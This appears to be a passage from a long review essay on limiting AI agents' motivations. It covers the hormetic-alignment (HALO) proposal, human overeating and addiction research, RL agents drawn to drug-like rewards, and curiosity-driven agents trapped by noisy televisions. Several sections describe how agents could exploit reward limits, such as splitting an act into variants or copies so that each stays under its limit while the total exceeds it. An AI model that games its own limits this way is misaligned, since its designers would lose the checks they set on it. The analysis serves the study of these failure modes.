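The journal version, Henry (2025), calls the method "hormetic alignment" instead of HALO. The algorithm and the paperclip limits are the same, but the claims are somewhat more modest. The paper presents the method as an addition to other ways of giving an AI values, such as written principles, and concedes that it "does not fully guarantee safety".

Neither version includes a learning agent that runs the algorithm, and there doesn't seem to be one elsewhere. The closest thing is an earlier program by the same group for recommendation systems, which choose what people see on social media. It uses opponent processes to reduce the share of harmful or polarising content when a user has recently seen a lot of it. The group has tested it only in simulations. Its task is also easier than HALO's, since someone has already sorted the content into types and the program only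 has to ration them.

Henry suggests Voyager as a test. Voyager is an agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and it stores each skill it learns as code. Each skill could have its own limit. Voyager would test the similarity search well because it keeps inventing new skills, and some of them presumably do much the same thing.

The settings are a larger obstacle than the software. Henry proposes to estimate them by asking people how they feel at many moments in daily life, perhaps with brain scans as well, but acknowledges that researchers have done little to measure how fast emotional responses fade. The method also requires a lot of computing and works poorly when the surroundings change.

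### Varying the act and dividing it up

Suppose the agent has reached its best pace for plain paperclips and starts making red ones. The search finds that the two are similar and gives red paperclips the same limit. But it copies only the settings, so red paperclips start with their own empty slow store. If the agent makes ten colours at 0.015 a minute each, it makes 0.15 a minute in total, six times the limit. Each colour has a score of +0.11 in the database, but the score for the office, which is affected by all of them, is about −1.7.

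Henry mentions that the search may have trouble telling near-identical behaviours apart. That would help here, because an agent that couldn't distinguish red from blue would count them together. But it is a disadvantage when small differences matter. For example, handing a patient a paracetamol tablet looks much like handing them a morphine tablet, but the limits should be very different.

A better solution would be to let each act add to the slow stores of similar acts, much as habituation to one stimulus carries over to others like it. If making a red paperclip counted as nine tenths of making a blue one, the agent would gain very little by changing colour. It could still look for actions that seem different but have the same result, such as ordering paperclips from a supplier.

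Copies of the agent cause the same problem. A hundred copies that each make 0.015 paperclips a minute make 1.5 a minute in total, though each is within its limit. The proposal has no rule for this. Henry says generosity has a limit that "any one agent" shouldn't exceed, and the same wording applied to paperclips would permit the hundred copies. Both versions suggest that several agents could pool what they learn in a shared database of values, which would give all the copies the same limits but wouldn't add up what they make.

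A shared total would solve this for one office, since each of the hundred copies could then make a paperclip only about every four and a half days. But it would be wrong for a factory that supplies 10,000 offices and ought to make 150 paperclips a minute. In the model, the reaction occurs in the people who receive the paperclips, so it makes sense to count how many each office gets, regardless of who made them or what colour they are. The agents would then need to know what other agents have delivered, including other companies' agents. This count also leaves out people who live next to the factory but receive no paperclips.

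### One terrible act, and one that should never stop

An agent can do serious harm with a single act, such as deleting a company's only backup. A limit on repetition prevents such an act only if the limit is zero. Under the proposal, the limit is zero for any act that does more harm than good the first time. An act unlike anything in the database goes to a person, who can set the limit to zero.

Both answers depend on someone recognising the harm beforehand, and the opponent processes don't help with that. The search could also make things worse. Deleting a backup closely resembles deleting an old file, which is harmless and common, so the agent might copy the settings for deleting old files and never ask a person. Henry admits that it is hard to tell apart behaviours that differ only in context, and to decide how unfamiliar an act must be before a person has to step in.

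The proposal works better than one might expect for useful acts that should go on indefinitely, because it limits their frequency, not their total. Henry and colleagues think it plausible that every behaviour has a limit on its frequency. Even generous people can run out of things to give, and too much laughter can be fatal. An agent that makes 0.015 paperclips a minute can continue for ever, at nearly 7,900 a year. A heart pacemaker also has a best pace and a dangerous one, and can run for years at the best one. It would need very different settings, since a best pace of 70 beats a minute requires a reaction that halves in about two seconds instead of three hours. A limit on the total number of beats would be disastrous, because the pacemaker would eventually stop.

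The method works less well when the right amount depends on events. An agent that answers emergency calls should answer all of them. If its limit is 50 an hour, based on ordinary days, and an earthquake brings 500, it will leave 450 people waiting. Henry notes that demand raises the value of an act and therefore its limit, but the algorithm has no step for updating the settings of a stored behaviour when demand changes. Removing the limit isn't an option either. Henry wants to exclude all settings under which an act stays beneficial at any pace, because those are the settings of a runaway paperclip maker. An agent that measured the need directly, such as by counting the callers still waiting, could answer all 500 calls and then stop.

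## How human appetites escape their checks

A robot that makes ten colours of paperclip can exceed its limit because each colour has its own allowance. Similarly, people tend to eat more when their food is varied. *How Sensory Properties of Foods Affect Human Feeding Behavior* (Rolls, Rowe and Rolls, 1982) describes an experiment in which people ate 33 per cent more when successive plates of sandwiches had four different fillings than when every plate had the same one.

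Human appetites evolved long before supermarkets, purified drugs and brain electrodes existed. Researchers have measured the effects of these things on people and other animals for decades, so humans are the best-documented case of a motivation system in an environment it did not evolve in.

### Variety at the table

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls came across the effect while recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, the neuron responded to a sweet food and stopped once the monkey had eaten its fill. Rolls then took a peanut out of his pocket, and the neuron responded strongly again.

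Barbara Rolls and her colleagues looked for the same thing in people. Hetherington (2020), in *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety*, interviewed her about the first results, published in 1981. In one experiment, 32 people rated eight foods, ate one of them until they were full and rated all eight again. The food they had eaten lost more appeal than the others. In another, 24 people ate either sausages or cheese and crackers, and then got an unexpected second course. They ate more of the second course when it was the food they hadn't just eaten.

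Sensory-specific satiety is the drop in a food's appeal, relative to other foods, after a person eats it. Despite its name, it is closer to habituation than to satiation as defined earlier. It occurs with foods that have almost no calories, and it is strongest about two minutes after eating, before the body has absorbed much. According to the paper *Sensory specific satiety*, it even occurs in patients with amnesia who can't remember having eaten. Barbara Rolls doesn't think it is just habituation, though, because it also depends on what people have learned about foods over a lifetime.

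The effect of variety on eating depends on what varies. In 1982 Rolls and colleagues varied one feature of a food at a time and compared how much people ate with how much they ate when given only their favourite version. People ate 15 per cent more cream-cheese sandwiches when there were three flavours, and 14 per cent more pasta when there were three shapes. Four colours of Smarties, a chocolate sweet, didn't increase eating, even though 14 of the 24 people thought the colours tasted different.

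The pleasantness ratings, which people marked on a 100-millimetre line, suggest why. Ratings fell by 45 millimetres for the colour of Smartie they had been eating and by 33 for the other colours, so switching colour restored little of the pleasure. With pasta, ratings fell by 24 millimetres for the shape they had eaten and by only 9 for the others. The less the decline spreads to the next food, the more appetite remains for it. The designer of an artificial motivation system similarly has to decide how much making a red paperclip should reduce the desire to make a blue one.

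Larger differences between foods can have larger effects on how much people eat. In one study, people ate 60 per cent more in a four-course meal than in a single course. *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal* (Embling, Pink and colleagues, 2021) combined 30 studies and found a smaller average effect, about 0.4 standard deviations. Results varied a lot between studies, and most studies had weaknesses that could have biased their results.

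Barbara Rolls thinks sensory-specific satiety is useful because it pushes people towards a varied, and so more balanced, diet. It probably did this well when most of the available foods were nutritious. When her group gave rats their ordinary food plus crackers, biscuits and chocolate, the rats ate more than those given only one of these extras. After seven weeks they were still eating more and had gained weight. A single food may have the same effect. *How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing* proposes that contrasting flavours in one biscuit keep renewing its appeal, though this is still a hypothesis.

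### Ultra-processed food

Variety is only one way for food to get past the checks. Ultra-processed foods, such as most breakfast cereals, sweets and mass-produced bread, are industrial products that combine food extracts with additives. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested them on 20 adults who lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. Each person had two weeks of ultra-processed food and two weeks of unprocessed food, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The team matched the two diets, as served, for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

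In one trial, people ate about 508 kilocalories a day more on an ultra-processed diet than on the comparison diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 on the other. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* breaks down the extra energy into about 280 kilocalories of carbohydrate and 230 of fat, with no increase in protein. Something seems to have kept protein intake near a target while carbohydrate and fat intake rose, but the trial wasn't designed to test that.

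*Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* points out that the participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant, so bulk may matter more than taste. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later analysis of the same trial, found that the unprocessed meals people chose weighed 57 per cent more than those on the other diet but contained fewer kilocalories, about 719 against 830, or roughly 1.1 per gram against 2.0. If fullness depends partly on the weight of food in the stomach, people will eat more calories before feeling full when the food is calorie-dense.

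Eating speed may matter too. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (2025), Forde, Heuven and colleagues gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures that slow them down. Eating speed affected how much they ate throughout. A delay in feeling full would produce this effect. If fullness takes ten minutes to register, someone who eats 60 kilocalories a minute takes in 600 before feeling full, compared with 400 for someone who eats 40 a minute.

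The longest feeding trial so far gave a milder result. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, delivered free meals to 55 overweight adults in England for eight weeks on each of two diets, both of which followed official British guidelines. People lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. They also reported better control over their cravings on the minimally processed diet, but liked its flavours less. Ten people dropped out while on that diet and none while on the ultra-processed one.

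Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, argues that the diets in these trials differ in too many ways to blame the results on processing. In a Danish trial with 43 men, for example, the ultra-processed diet had 51 grams of added sugar per 1,000 kilocalories and the other had 2.5. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, add that no trial among people living at home has found weight gain on the more processed diet. But many of those trials were weak tests. In one from 2025, the groups ended up getting 20 and 14 per cent of their energy from ultra-processed food, and a 2026 trial with children lost 44 per cent of its participants.

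Hall's result is good evidence that people can eat well past their needs without noticing any difference in pleasure, at least for two weeks. Nobody has established which property of the food is responsible, or how long the effect lasts.

### Pressing the lever

Food still has to pass through the stomach, but in the early 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner bypassed the rest of the body by implanting electrodes in rats' brains and letting the rats switch on the current with a lever. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) gives the best-known figure for how often they pressed it, 1,920 times an hour, or about once every two seconds. The current met no bodily need, so satiation could not limit the pressing. Contrary to a popular story, no rats died in the original experiments, but a 1971 study seemed to show that rats would keep pressing until they starved.

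Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson concluded that *wanting* a thing and *liking* it are separate processes. Their work gave reason to doubt that the rats were enjoying themselves, as researchers had assumed for years. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, describes how they measured pleasure separately from motivation, by watching the faces that rats make when something tastes good or bad. Changing the rats' dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, changed how strongly a reward drove their behaviour but not their facial expressions, which did respond to changes in the brain's opioid signals.

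People report sensory-specific satiety as a fall in liking, so if something has separately raised their wanting, they can go on eating, smoking or gambling after the pleasure has gone. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) describe wanting as the product of what an animal has learned about a cue and its brain state when it meets the cue again. A drug that alters that state could therefore strengthen an old want without any new learning.

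Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, and many patients take *dopamine agonists*, drugs that act on dopamine receptors. Some of them start to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. The largest survey, the DOMINION study, covered more than 3,000 patients. According to *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, 14 per cent of them had at least one impulse control disorder, and a third of those had several. In a French study, 46 per cent of patients on dopamine agonists developed one within five years.

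The rates depend heavily on the questions asked. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found binge eating in 23.2 per cent of patients, compulsive shopping in 15.1 per cent and compulsive gambling in 4.2 per cent. But *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* reports that about 18 per cent of untreated patients screen positive for at least one of these behaviours, a rate similar to that in healthy people. In one of those studies, none of the 18 patients who screened positive met the formal criteria for a disorder.

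Comparisons within a single survey are more informative. In the European survey, every such behaviour was more common among patients taking dopamine agonists than among those who had never taken them, and most were also more common than among those who had stopped. Patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, so other differences between them could explain part of this. Still, *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* identifies the drugs as the strongest risk factor, but says the mechanism is poorly understood. One change to a shared signal seems able to remove the checks on both gambling and eating, even though they serve different needs.

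### Redish's model of addiction

The neuroscientist David Redish proposed a precise account of how a drug could do this in 2004. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, starts from ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate $V$ of how much future reward each situation leads to. When it moves from one situation to the next and receives a reward $R$, it calculates its surprise:

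$$\delta = \gamma^d\,[R + V_{\text{next}}] - V_{\text{now}}$$

Here $\gamma^d$ is the discount for a delay $d$. The agent then corrects its estimate by a fraction $\eta$ of the surprise:

$$V_{\text{now}} \leftarrow V_{\text{now}} + \eta\,\delta$$

Once the agent fully expects the reward, $\delta$ is zero and learning stops. Dopamine bursts in the brain behave much like $\delta$ and disappear once the animal has learned to expect the reward.

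Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine chemically, whatever the animal expects. Redish therefore adds a surge $D$ that no prediction can cancel:

$$\delta = \max\{\gamma^d\,[R + V_{\text{next}}] - V_{\text{now}} + D,\; D\}$$

Suppose food and the drug each give a real reward of 10, the drug adds a surge of 2, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Suppose also that delays don't matter and nothing of value comes afterwards.

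| Time taken | Food: surprise | Food: value after | Drug: surprise | Drug: value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2nd | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3rd | 2.5 | 8.75 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4th | 1.25 | 9.38 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 5th | 0.63 | 9.69 | 2 | 12.5 |

The value of food approaches 10 and stays there. The value of the drug exceeds its real reward by the third dose. Ordinary learning would then lower it, but the surprise from the drug can't fall below 2, so each further dose adds 1. After 100 doses the value is 107.5. Repetition has strengthened the want, which is the reverse of habituation.

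The drug's value runs away only because of the floor in the formula. If the drug just added 2 to the surprise, the surprise would be $12 - V$ and the value would settle at 12, a fifth too high. So the model depends on the brain being unable to register disappointment while the drug is acting, which is a much stronger assumption than extra dopamine.

In Redish's simulations, the real reward was 1.0 and the surge only 0.025. With $\eta$ at 0.5, the surge would need 80 doses to add as much value as the reward. This gives a plausible account of how addiction develops, in which people first take a drug because it is rewarding and only slowly become unable to stop.

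In the model, an addicted agent can still choose something other than the drug, because it picks options in proportion to their values. If the alternative is worth 20, the agent picks the drug 38 per cent of the time after five doses and 84 per cent after 100. A better alternative lowers both figures. Redish suggests that this may be why some patients use less cocaine when a clinic pays them in vouchers for staying off it, and why the vouchers work better for some people than others. The model also predicts that demand for a drug becomes less sensitive to its price as use continues.

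Redish doubted that the value could really grow without limit, because the brain adapts to drugs. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective after each dose, the value stayed finite. In the example above, the drug's value would end up at a little over 100, still ten times its real reward.

### Testing the model

One of Redish's predictions was that *blocking* would not occur with cocaine. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the food, the animal learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no surprise to learn from. With cocaine there should always be some surprise, so the animal should learn about the light as well.

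Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this and found that cocaine does produce blocking in animals, like any other expected reward.

The results of a second test also didn't fit Redish's model. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that gave the same dose, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. Under Redish's formula, the remaining lever should still gain value. If its value is 12.5 and the smaller dose has a reward of 5 and a surge of 1, the surprise is 1 and the value rises to 13. An animal that learns from disappointment should instead value the lever less.

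A later experiment by Jaffe and colleagues (2014) partly supported the model. They found blocking with nicotine in most rats, but not in those that responded most strongly to nicotine. These rats did show blocking with food. Redish now thinks that ordinary rats take cocaine to keep its level in the body near a target, which is a working form of satiation, and that only a minority have the runaway values that his model describes. This is reasonable, but he drew the distinction after the model had failed its first tests, and it still needs experiments that identify the vulnerable animals in advance.

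*Disordered gambling* objects that the model treats addiction as something only drugs can cause, yet people become addicted to slot machines. Redish and colleagues proposed a separate mechanism for gambling in 2007. In their model, a win raises the value of the situation, while a loss can make the gambler conclude that it was a different situation. Suppose a bet pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. A learner that counts every result will value the bet at about 5, but one that attributes its losses to a different situation ("the table was cold") will value it at nearly 10.

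Other models explain why people continue to take a drug they have resolved to give up. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuet* models decisions at several levels, from abstract plans down to movements, and the drug inflates the value of taking it a little more at each level down. Taking the drug can then have a negative value in the person's plans and a positive one in their habits. Redish now thinks that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, and that different people need different treatments.

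### Snakes that eat a drug

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to produce addiction in agents that play the video game Snake. The snake moves around a grid of 64 cells and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Eating an ordinary seed earned 20 points and made the snake one cell longer. The team added a "drug" that earned more points but made the snake much longer, and so more likely to crash.

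In the strongest version, the drug gave the snake 120 points and made it eight cells longer. That is 15 points per cell, compared with 20 for a seed, so a snake good enough to fill the grid would do better on seeds. The team trained 20 agents for each version. Agents in a world where the drug did nothing scored highest. The others ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant.

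Calling these agents addicted seems too strong. The drug in the game is a large reward with a later cost, and it produces no surge that prediction can't cancel, so its value stays finite, as food's does. A snake that usually crashes early may even be right to take the 120 points while it can. Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that would guarantee addiction, and they say their strongest drug met it. But the condition requires $(k-1)/0.9$ to exceed 60, where $k$ is the drug's reward relative to a seed's. With $k = 6$ this gives only 5.6, and the drug would have needed to be worth more than 55 seeds. They acknowledge that more exploration during training might solve the problem.

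*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated three-dimensional space, where a single setting controlled the strength of a drug-like signal. At settings of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, a measure of the agents' drug-seeking was 0.00, 0.63, 0.78 and 0.74, while the amount they moved stayed about the same. The study attributes the drug-seeking to the structure of the reward because the behaviour appeared with different kinds of agent and surroundings. Since the designers added the drug signal deliberately, the experiment shows what such a signal does but not how often one would arise by accident.

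### Why most people stop

Most people who try an addictive drug don't become addicted, and neither do most laboratory animals. Redish describes studies in which most animals stopped taking a drug when the drawbacks became too great, and only a small proportion continued.

How strongly rats appear to crave cocaine depends on how experimenters measure it. In one standard test, a rat must press a lever once for the first dose, twice for the second, four times for the third and so on, up to about a thousand presses for a dose. Rats work harder for cocaine than for saccharin in this test, but when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let rats choose between the two, most preferred saccharin. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* attributes the extra pressing to cocaine's stimulant effect. When the experimenters added a ten-minute pause after each dose to let the stimulation wear off, the rats worked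 about as hard for cocaine as for sweet water. A minority of rats still choose cocaine over saccharin, and they will also cross an electrified floor to get it.

Having an alternative helps keep an appetite in check. A rat alone in a cage with one lever has no competing want, and neither did the cleaning robot that scored points only for corridors. People usually have other needs that a drug would interfere with, and friends, jobs and families they could lose. Drug use falls when prices rise, and people in experiments take less cocaine when they are offered more money instead. Social ties and laws plausibly work in the same way, by giving people more to lose. Rules about food can help too. In the English trial, the ultra-processed diet had to follow the official guidelines, and even on that diet people reported eating about 290 kilocalories a day less than usual.

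People also make rules for themselves. Humans and other animals discount delayed rewards in a way that can reverse their preferences as the rewards get closer. Suppose that a cigarette is worth 4, that going without it brings a benefit worth 10 three days later, and that a delay of $d$ days divides a value by $1 + d$. With the cigarette in hand, the choice is between 4 and 2.5, so the person smokes. Ten days earlier, the values were 0.36 and 0.71, so the person preferred not to smoke. Someone who knows this can act early, for instance by not keeping cigarettes at home.

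### What carries over to machines

Barbara Rolls's method would need little adapting to work on a machine. A designer could let a cleaning robot habituate to a job, then change the route, the room or the name of the task, one at a time, and measure how much extra cleaning each change produced. Her results with pasta shapes and Smartie colours suggest that the effects would be hard to predict.

Redish's runaway value is less likely to occur in artificial systems. In ordinary reinforcement-learning software, a very large reward produces a large but finite value, because the program calculates the surprise correctly, even when a reward is smaller than predicted. The value grows without limit only if something interferes with that calculation, such as a programming error or an agent that can alter its own learning. The gambler's mistake is a more realistic danger, because it requires only that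 an agent sort its failures into a different category from its successes.

Competing needs, the risk of losing friends and the fear of punishment restrain addiction in people, but a machine has these restraints only if a designer has given it something equivalent. Machines may also lack the variation found between people. When a drug addicts only a small minority, the majority can notice the problem, set rules and care for those affected. Ten thousand copies of one robot share the same weaknesses, so a stimulus that addicts one could addict them all.

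## Agents that get bored: curiosity and rising expectations

In Barbara Rolls's experiments, a new food revived an appetite that eating the old one had reduced. Some learning programs depend on novelty in a similar way, because their designers have built habituation into the reward. A curious agent gets less reward from things as they become familiar. If an agent's reward is measured against its expectations, a steady reward counts for less as the agent comes to expect it.

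### Rewarding surprise

Curiosity is useful when the reward for a task is rare. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built a maze of nine rooms in which the agent got 1 point only for reaching a goal in the room furthest from its start. An agent with only that reward never found the goal, so it had nothing to learn from. An agent that also got a reward for curiosity typically learned to reach the goal every time.

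At each step, a program predicts what their agent will see next, and the curiosity reward is the squared error of that prediction. The program predicts a compressed summary of each image because predicting every pixel worked badly. It learns from its mistakes, so a corridor that the agent has walked down many times yields almost no reward. The reward falls only if the agent learns to predict the stimulus, whereas in Stanley's equation the stimulus itself wears down the response.

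Even without any reward for winning, curious agents scored more than agents acting at random in at least 70 per cent of the Atari games tested. In many games, dying sent them back to the beginning, which bored them because they already knew it well, so they learned to stay alive. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other kept the ball going for so long that they broke the program running the game.

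### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so it keeps getting rewarded for changing the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The team hadn't seen this problem in the games and built the maze to demonstrate it. They note that the distraction doesn't have to be truly random, since an agent that learns poorly can also keep getting rewarded for something a better learner could predict.

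The table compares three ways to reward curiosity. In this simplified example, the agent's prediction error for a corridor starts at 8 and halves with each visit. Its error for the television also starts at 8 but cannot fall below 6, because that much is noise that no learner can remove.

| Visit | Error: corridor, television | Fall in error: corridor, television | Error above the noise: corridor, television |
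|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8, 8 | 4, 1 | 8, 2 |
| 2nd | 4, 7 | 2, 0.5 | 4, 1 |
| 3rd | 2, 6.5 | 1, 0.25 | 2, 0.5 |
| 4th | 1, 6.25 | 0.5, 0.13 | 1, 0.25 |

If the reward is the error itself, the television's reward is higher from the second visit onwards and never falls below 6. If the reward is the fall in error (*learning progress*) or the error above the noise, the agent may look at the television a few times but eventually loses interest in both.

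### Repairs and how well they work

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its first fix to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward for prediction error and also a reward for errors that shrink over time.

Learning progress is hard to measure, because one unusually predictable picture can look like progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, deal with this by training a second network to estimate the average error that the previous version of the agent's model would have made. The reward is that estimate minus the current model's error. In one test, a simulated car explored a valley and could take an extra action that replaced its observations with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the car visited.

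| What the agent got a reward for | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Novelty within the episode | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise (the 2021 method) | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Prediction error was one of the best rewards without noise but the worst with it. Learning progress did best with noise, but without noise, agents rewarded for it explored less than agents given three of the other rewards. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also unreliable, because there were only five runs and their results varied a lot.

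Another fix is to reward novelty within an *episode*, which is one attempt at the task. The agent remembers what it has seen since the attempt began and gets a reward for anything different. Clearing this memory between attempts makes everything count as new again, which helps if every attempt takes place in a different maze. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) contrasts these rewards with ones that measure novelty against everything the agent has ever seen.

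Counting what an agent has seen works only if the agent can recognise the same thing twice. In *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a little random noise to an agent's view of a maze. NovelD, a leading method that relies on such counts, failed completely because every view now looked new. Their own method measures how many steps the agent would need to reach its present situation from any earlier one. Noise in the view doesn't add steps, so the method kept working. However, in the table above, where it is listed as the episodic method, noise reduced its coverage from 82 to 54 per cent. The method seems to cope better with a little noise in the agent's view than with a source of noise that the agent can switch on.

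The third repair estimates the noise and subtracts it. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested this in a grid of 900 cells, each showing the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid always showed the same picture, while cells in the other half showed new random pixels on every visit. The best possible guess for a random pixel is halfway between black and white, so the error in that half never averages less than about $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$. A second network, the critic, learned how much error to expect in each cell, and the reward was the error above that level.

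After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured how well each agent could predict the pictures in the learnable half. These are the remaining errors:

| Reward | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Novelty of the picture | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Learning progress, measured from one step | 2.94 |
| None (random wandering) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of the position | 2.22 |
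| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise | 1.74 |

Four of the five older kinds of curiosity did worse than random wandering. Learning progress did badly here because it depended on a single noisy measurement. Hou and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating an average.

If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the agent keeps coming back, and each visit corrects the estimate. Overestimating the noise could be a longer-lasting mistake, because the agent then has little reason to return. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only in this small grid, where random wandering already works fairly well.

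None of these fixes necessarily protects an agent from an endless supply of new things to learn. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a curious agent that would get bored with a television showing a few preset images in random order, but could watch for ever if the images were always new. The paper suggests rewarding changes in the prediction error instead of the error itself. If the error is 1 in the corridor and 7 at the television, turning to the television gives a reward of 6, continuing to watch gives 0, and turning away gives −6. With discounting, each step of watching also brings a small penalty, so an agent that watches for ever gains nothing over one that never looked. The rewards telescope, as they do in homeostatic reinforcement learning. Metoyer points out that the ordinary reward for prediction error has no such cap.

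A curious agent can also neglect its task for things it can actually learn. *Venture* (2026), a method for training robots, limits this by giving novelty a small weight. At the start, the average novelty reward per episode is a tenth of the reward for one success, and it fell to about a twentieth over the next four rounds of training. The robot still gets a novelty reward after mastering the task, because there may be a faster way to do it and the robot's surroundings may change. The weight limits only the average, so an unusually interesting object could still earn the robot much more than a tenth of the reward for a success.

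In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on mathematics and found that adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward for correct answers made the results worse. They instead used separate explorer models, which got the bonus for finding unusual correct solutions. With the explorers, the average score on five mathematics tests was 48.9 per cent, compared with 47.3 per cent for ordinary training with four times as many steps.

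### Reward compared with expectation

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they want, when both habits seem to make them unhappy. They gave simulated agents the reward

$$f = w_1\,r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho).$$

Here $r$ is the reward the designer cares about, such as 1 point for food. $Q$ is the value the agent has learned to expect from the action, so the second term shrinks as the agent gets used to a reward. The third term compares the reward with an *aspiration level* $\rho$, which the designer sets. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ determine how much each term counts. The agent learns from $f$, but the designer judges it by the total of $r$.

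Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, with different aspiration levels, in several grid worlds containing walls, food and a few harmful cells. The table gives the average food reward that the best agent of each kind collected.

| World | Food reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
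| 7 × 7, each meal sends the agent to a random cell | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13, each meal sends the agent to a random cell | low | low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helps because it makes the agent dissatisfied with places that have no food. Suppose four cells lie in a row, with the agent in the first and food in the last, and the aspiration level is 0.95. The first cell gives the agent $0 - 0.95 = -0.95$, so it moves to the second, which it hasn't yet learned to dislike, then to the third and fourth. An agent that learns only from food gets 0 in each of the first three cells and has no reason to prefer an unvisited cell to one it has just left.

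Getting used to a reward helps an agent when the food moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that gets 1 point at every step comes to value the food cell at 100. The comparing agent gets only 0.05 per step and values it at 5, and the agent that uses both expectation and comparison values it at 1.04. If the food disappears and each agent corrects its estimate by a tenth of its prediction error, one step without food lowers these values to 99.9, 4.9 and 0.84, so the first agent waits a very long time at the empty cell.

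These benefits depend on a well-chosen aspiration level. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a reward of 0.1 for standing in an empty cell, and will probably never find the food. In a simplified version of the largest world, where every meal sent the agent back to its starting place, even the best fixed aspiration led the comparing agent to value the starting place less with every return. It began to put off eating to avoid going back there. In one run, it took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding expectation prevented this, because when an agent already expects the starting place to be bad, getting 0 there is better than expected. Lowering the aspiration by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life also helped.

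Dubey and colleagues treat $f$ as a rough measure of the agent's happiness, which they admit is simplistic. By that measure, some agents were unhappy and gained nothing from it. In one experiment, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with average rewards between 0.87 and 1. An agent with an aspiration of 3.5 was disappointed on average whichever option it chose, and it earned 4,786 points, compared with 4,792 for an agent that made no comparisons.

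In another experiment the payoffs drifted constantly, and the most successful agent raised its aspiration at every step. It earned 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for the agent that made no comparisons, but its happiness kept falling because its aspiration rose faster than its earnings. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may contribute to overconsumption in people, but this is only an analogy, since none of their agents could use up a resource. The mechanism also differs from the compulsive gambling and eating of some Parkinson's patients, which drugs can cause without changing what a person aspires to.

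### Getting used to more

Getting used to a reward can make an agent seek more of it. Suppose an agent's adjusted reward each day is what it receives minus what it expects, and its expectation then moves halfway to what it received. One agent receives 10 every day. Another increases its intake to keep its adjusted reward at 10.

| Day | Steady intake: received, expected | Adjusted reward | Rising intake: received, expected | Adjusted reward |
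|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 0 | 10 | 10, 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10, 5 | 5 | 15, 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10, 7.5 | 2.5 | 20, 10 | 10 |
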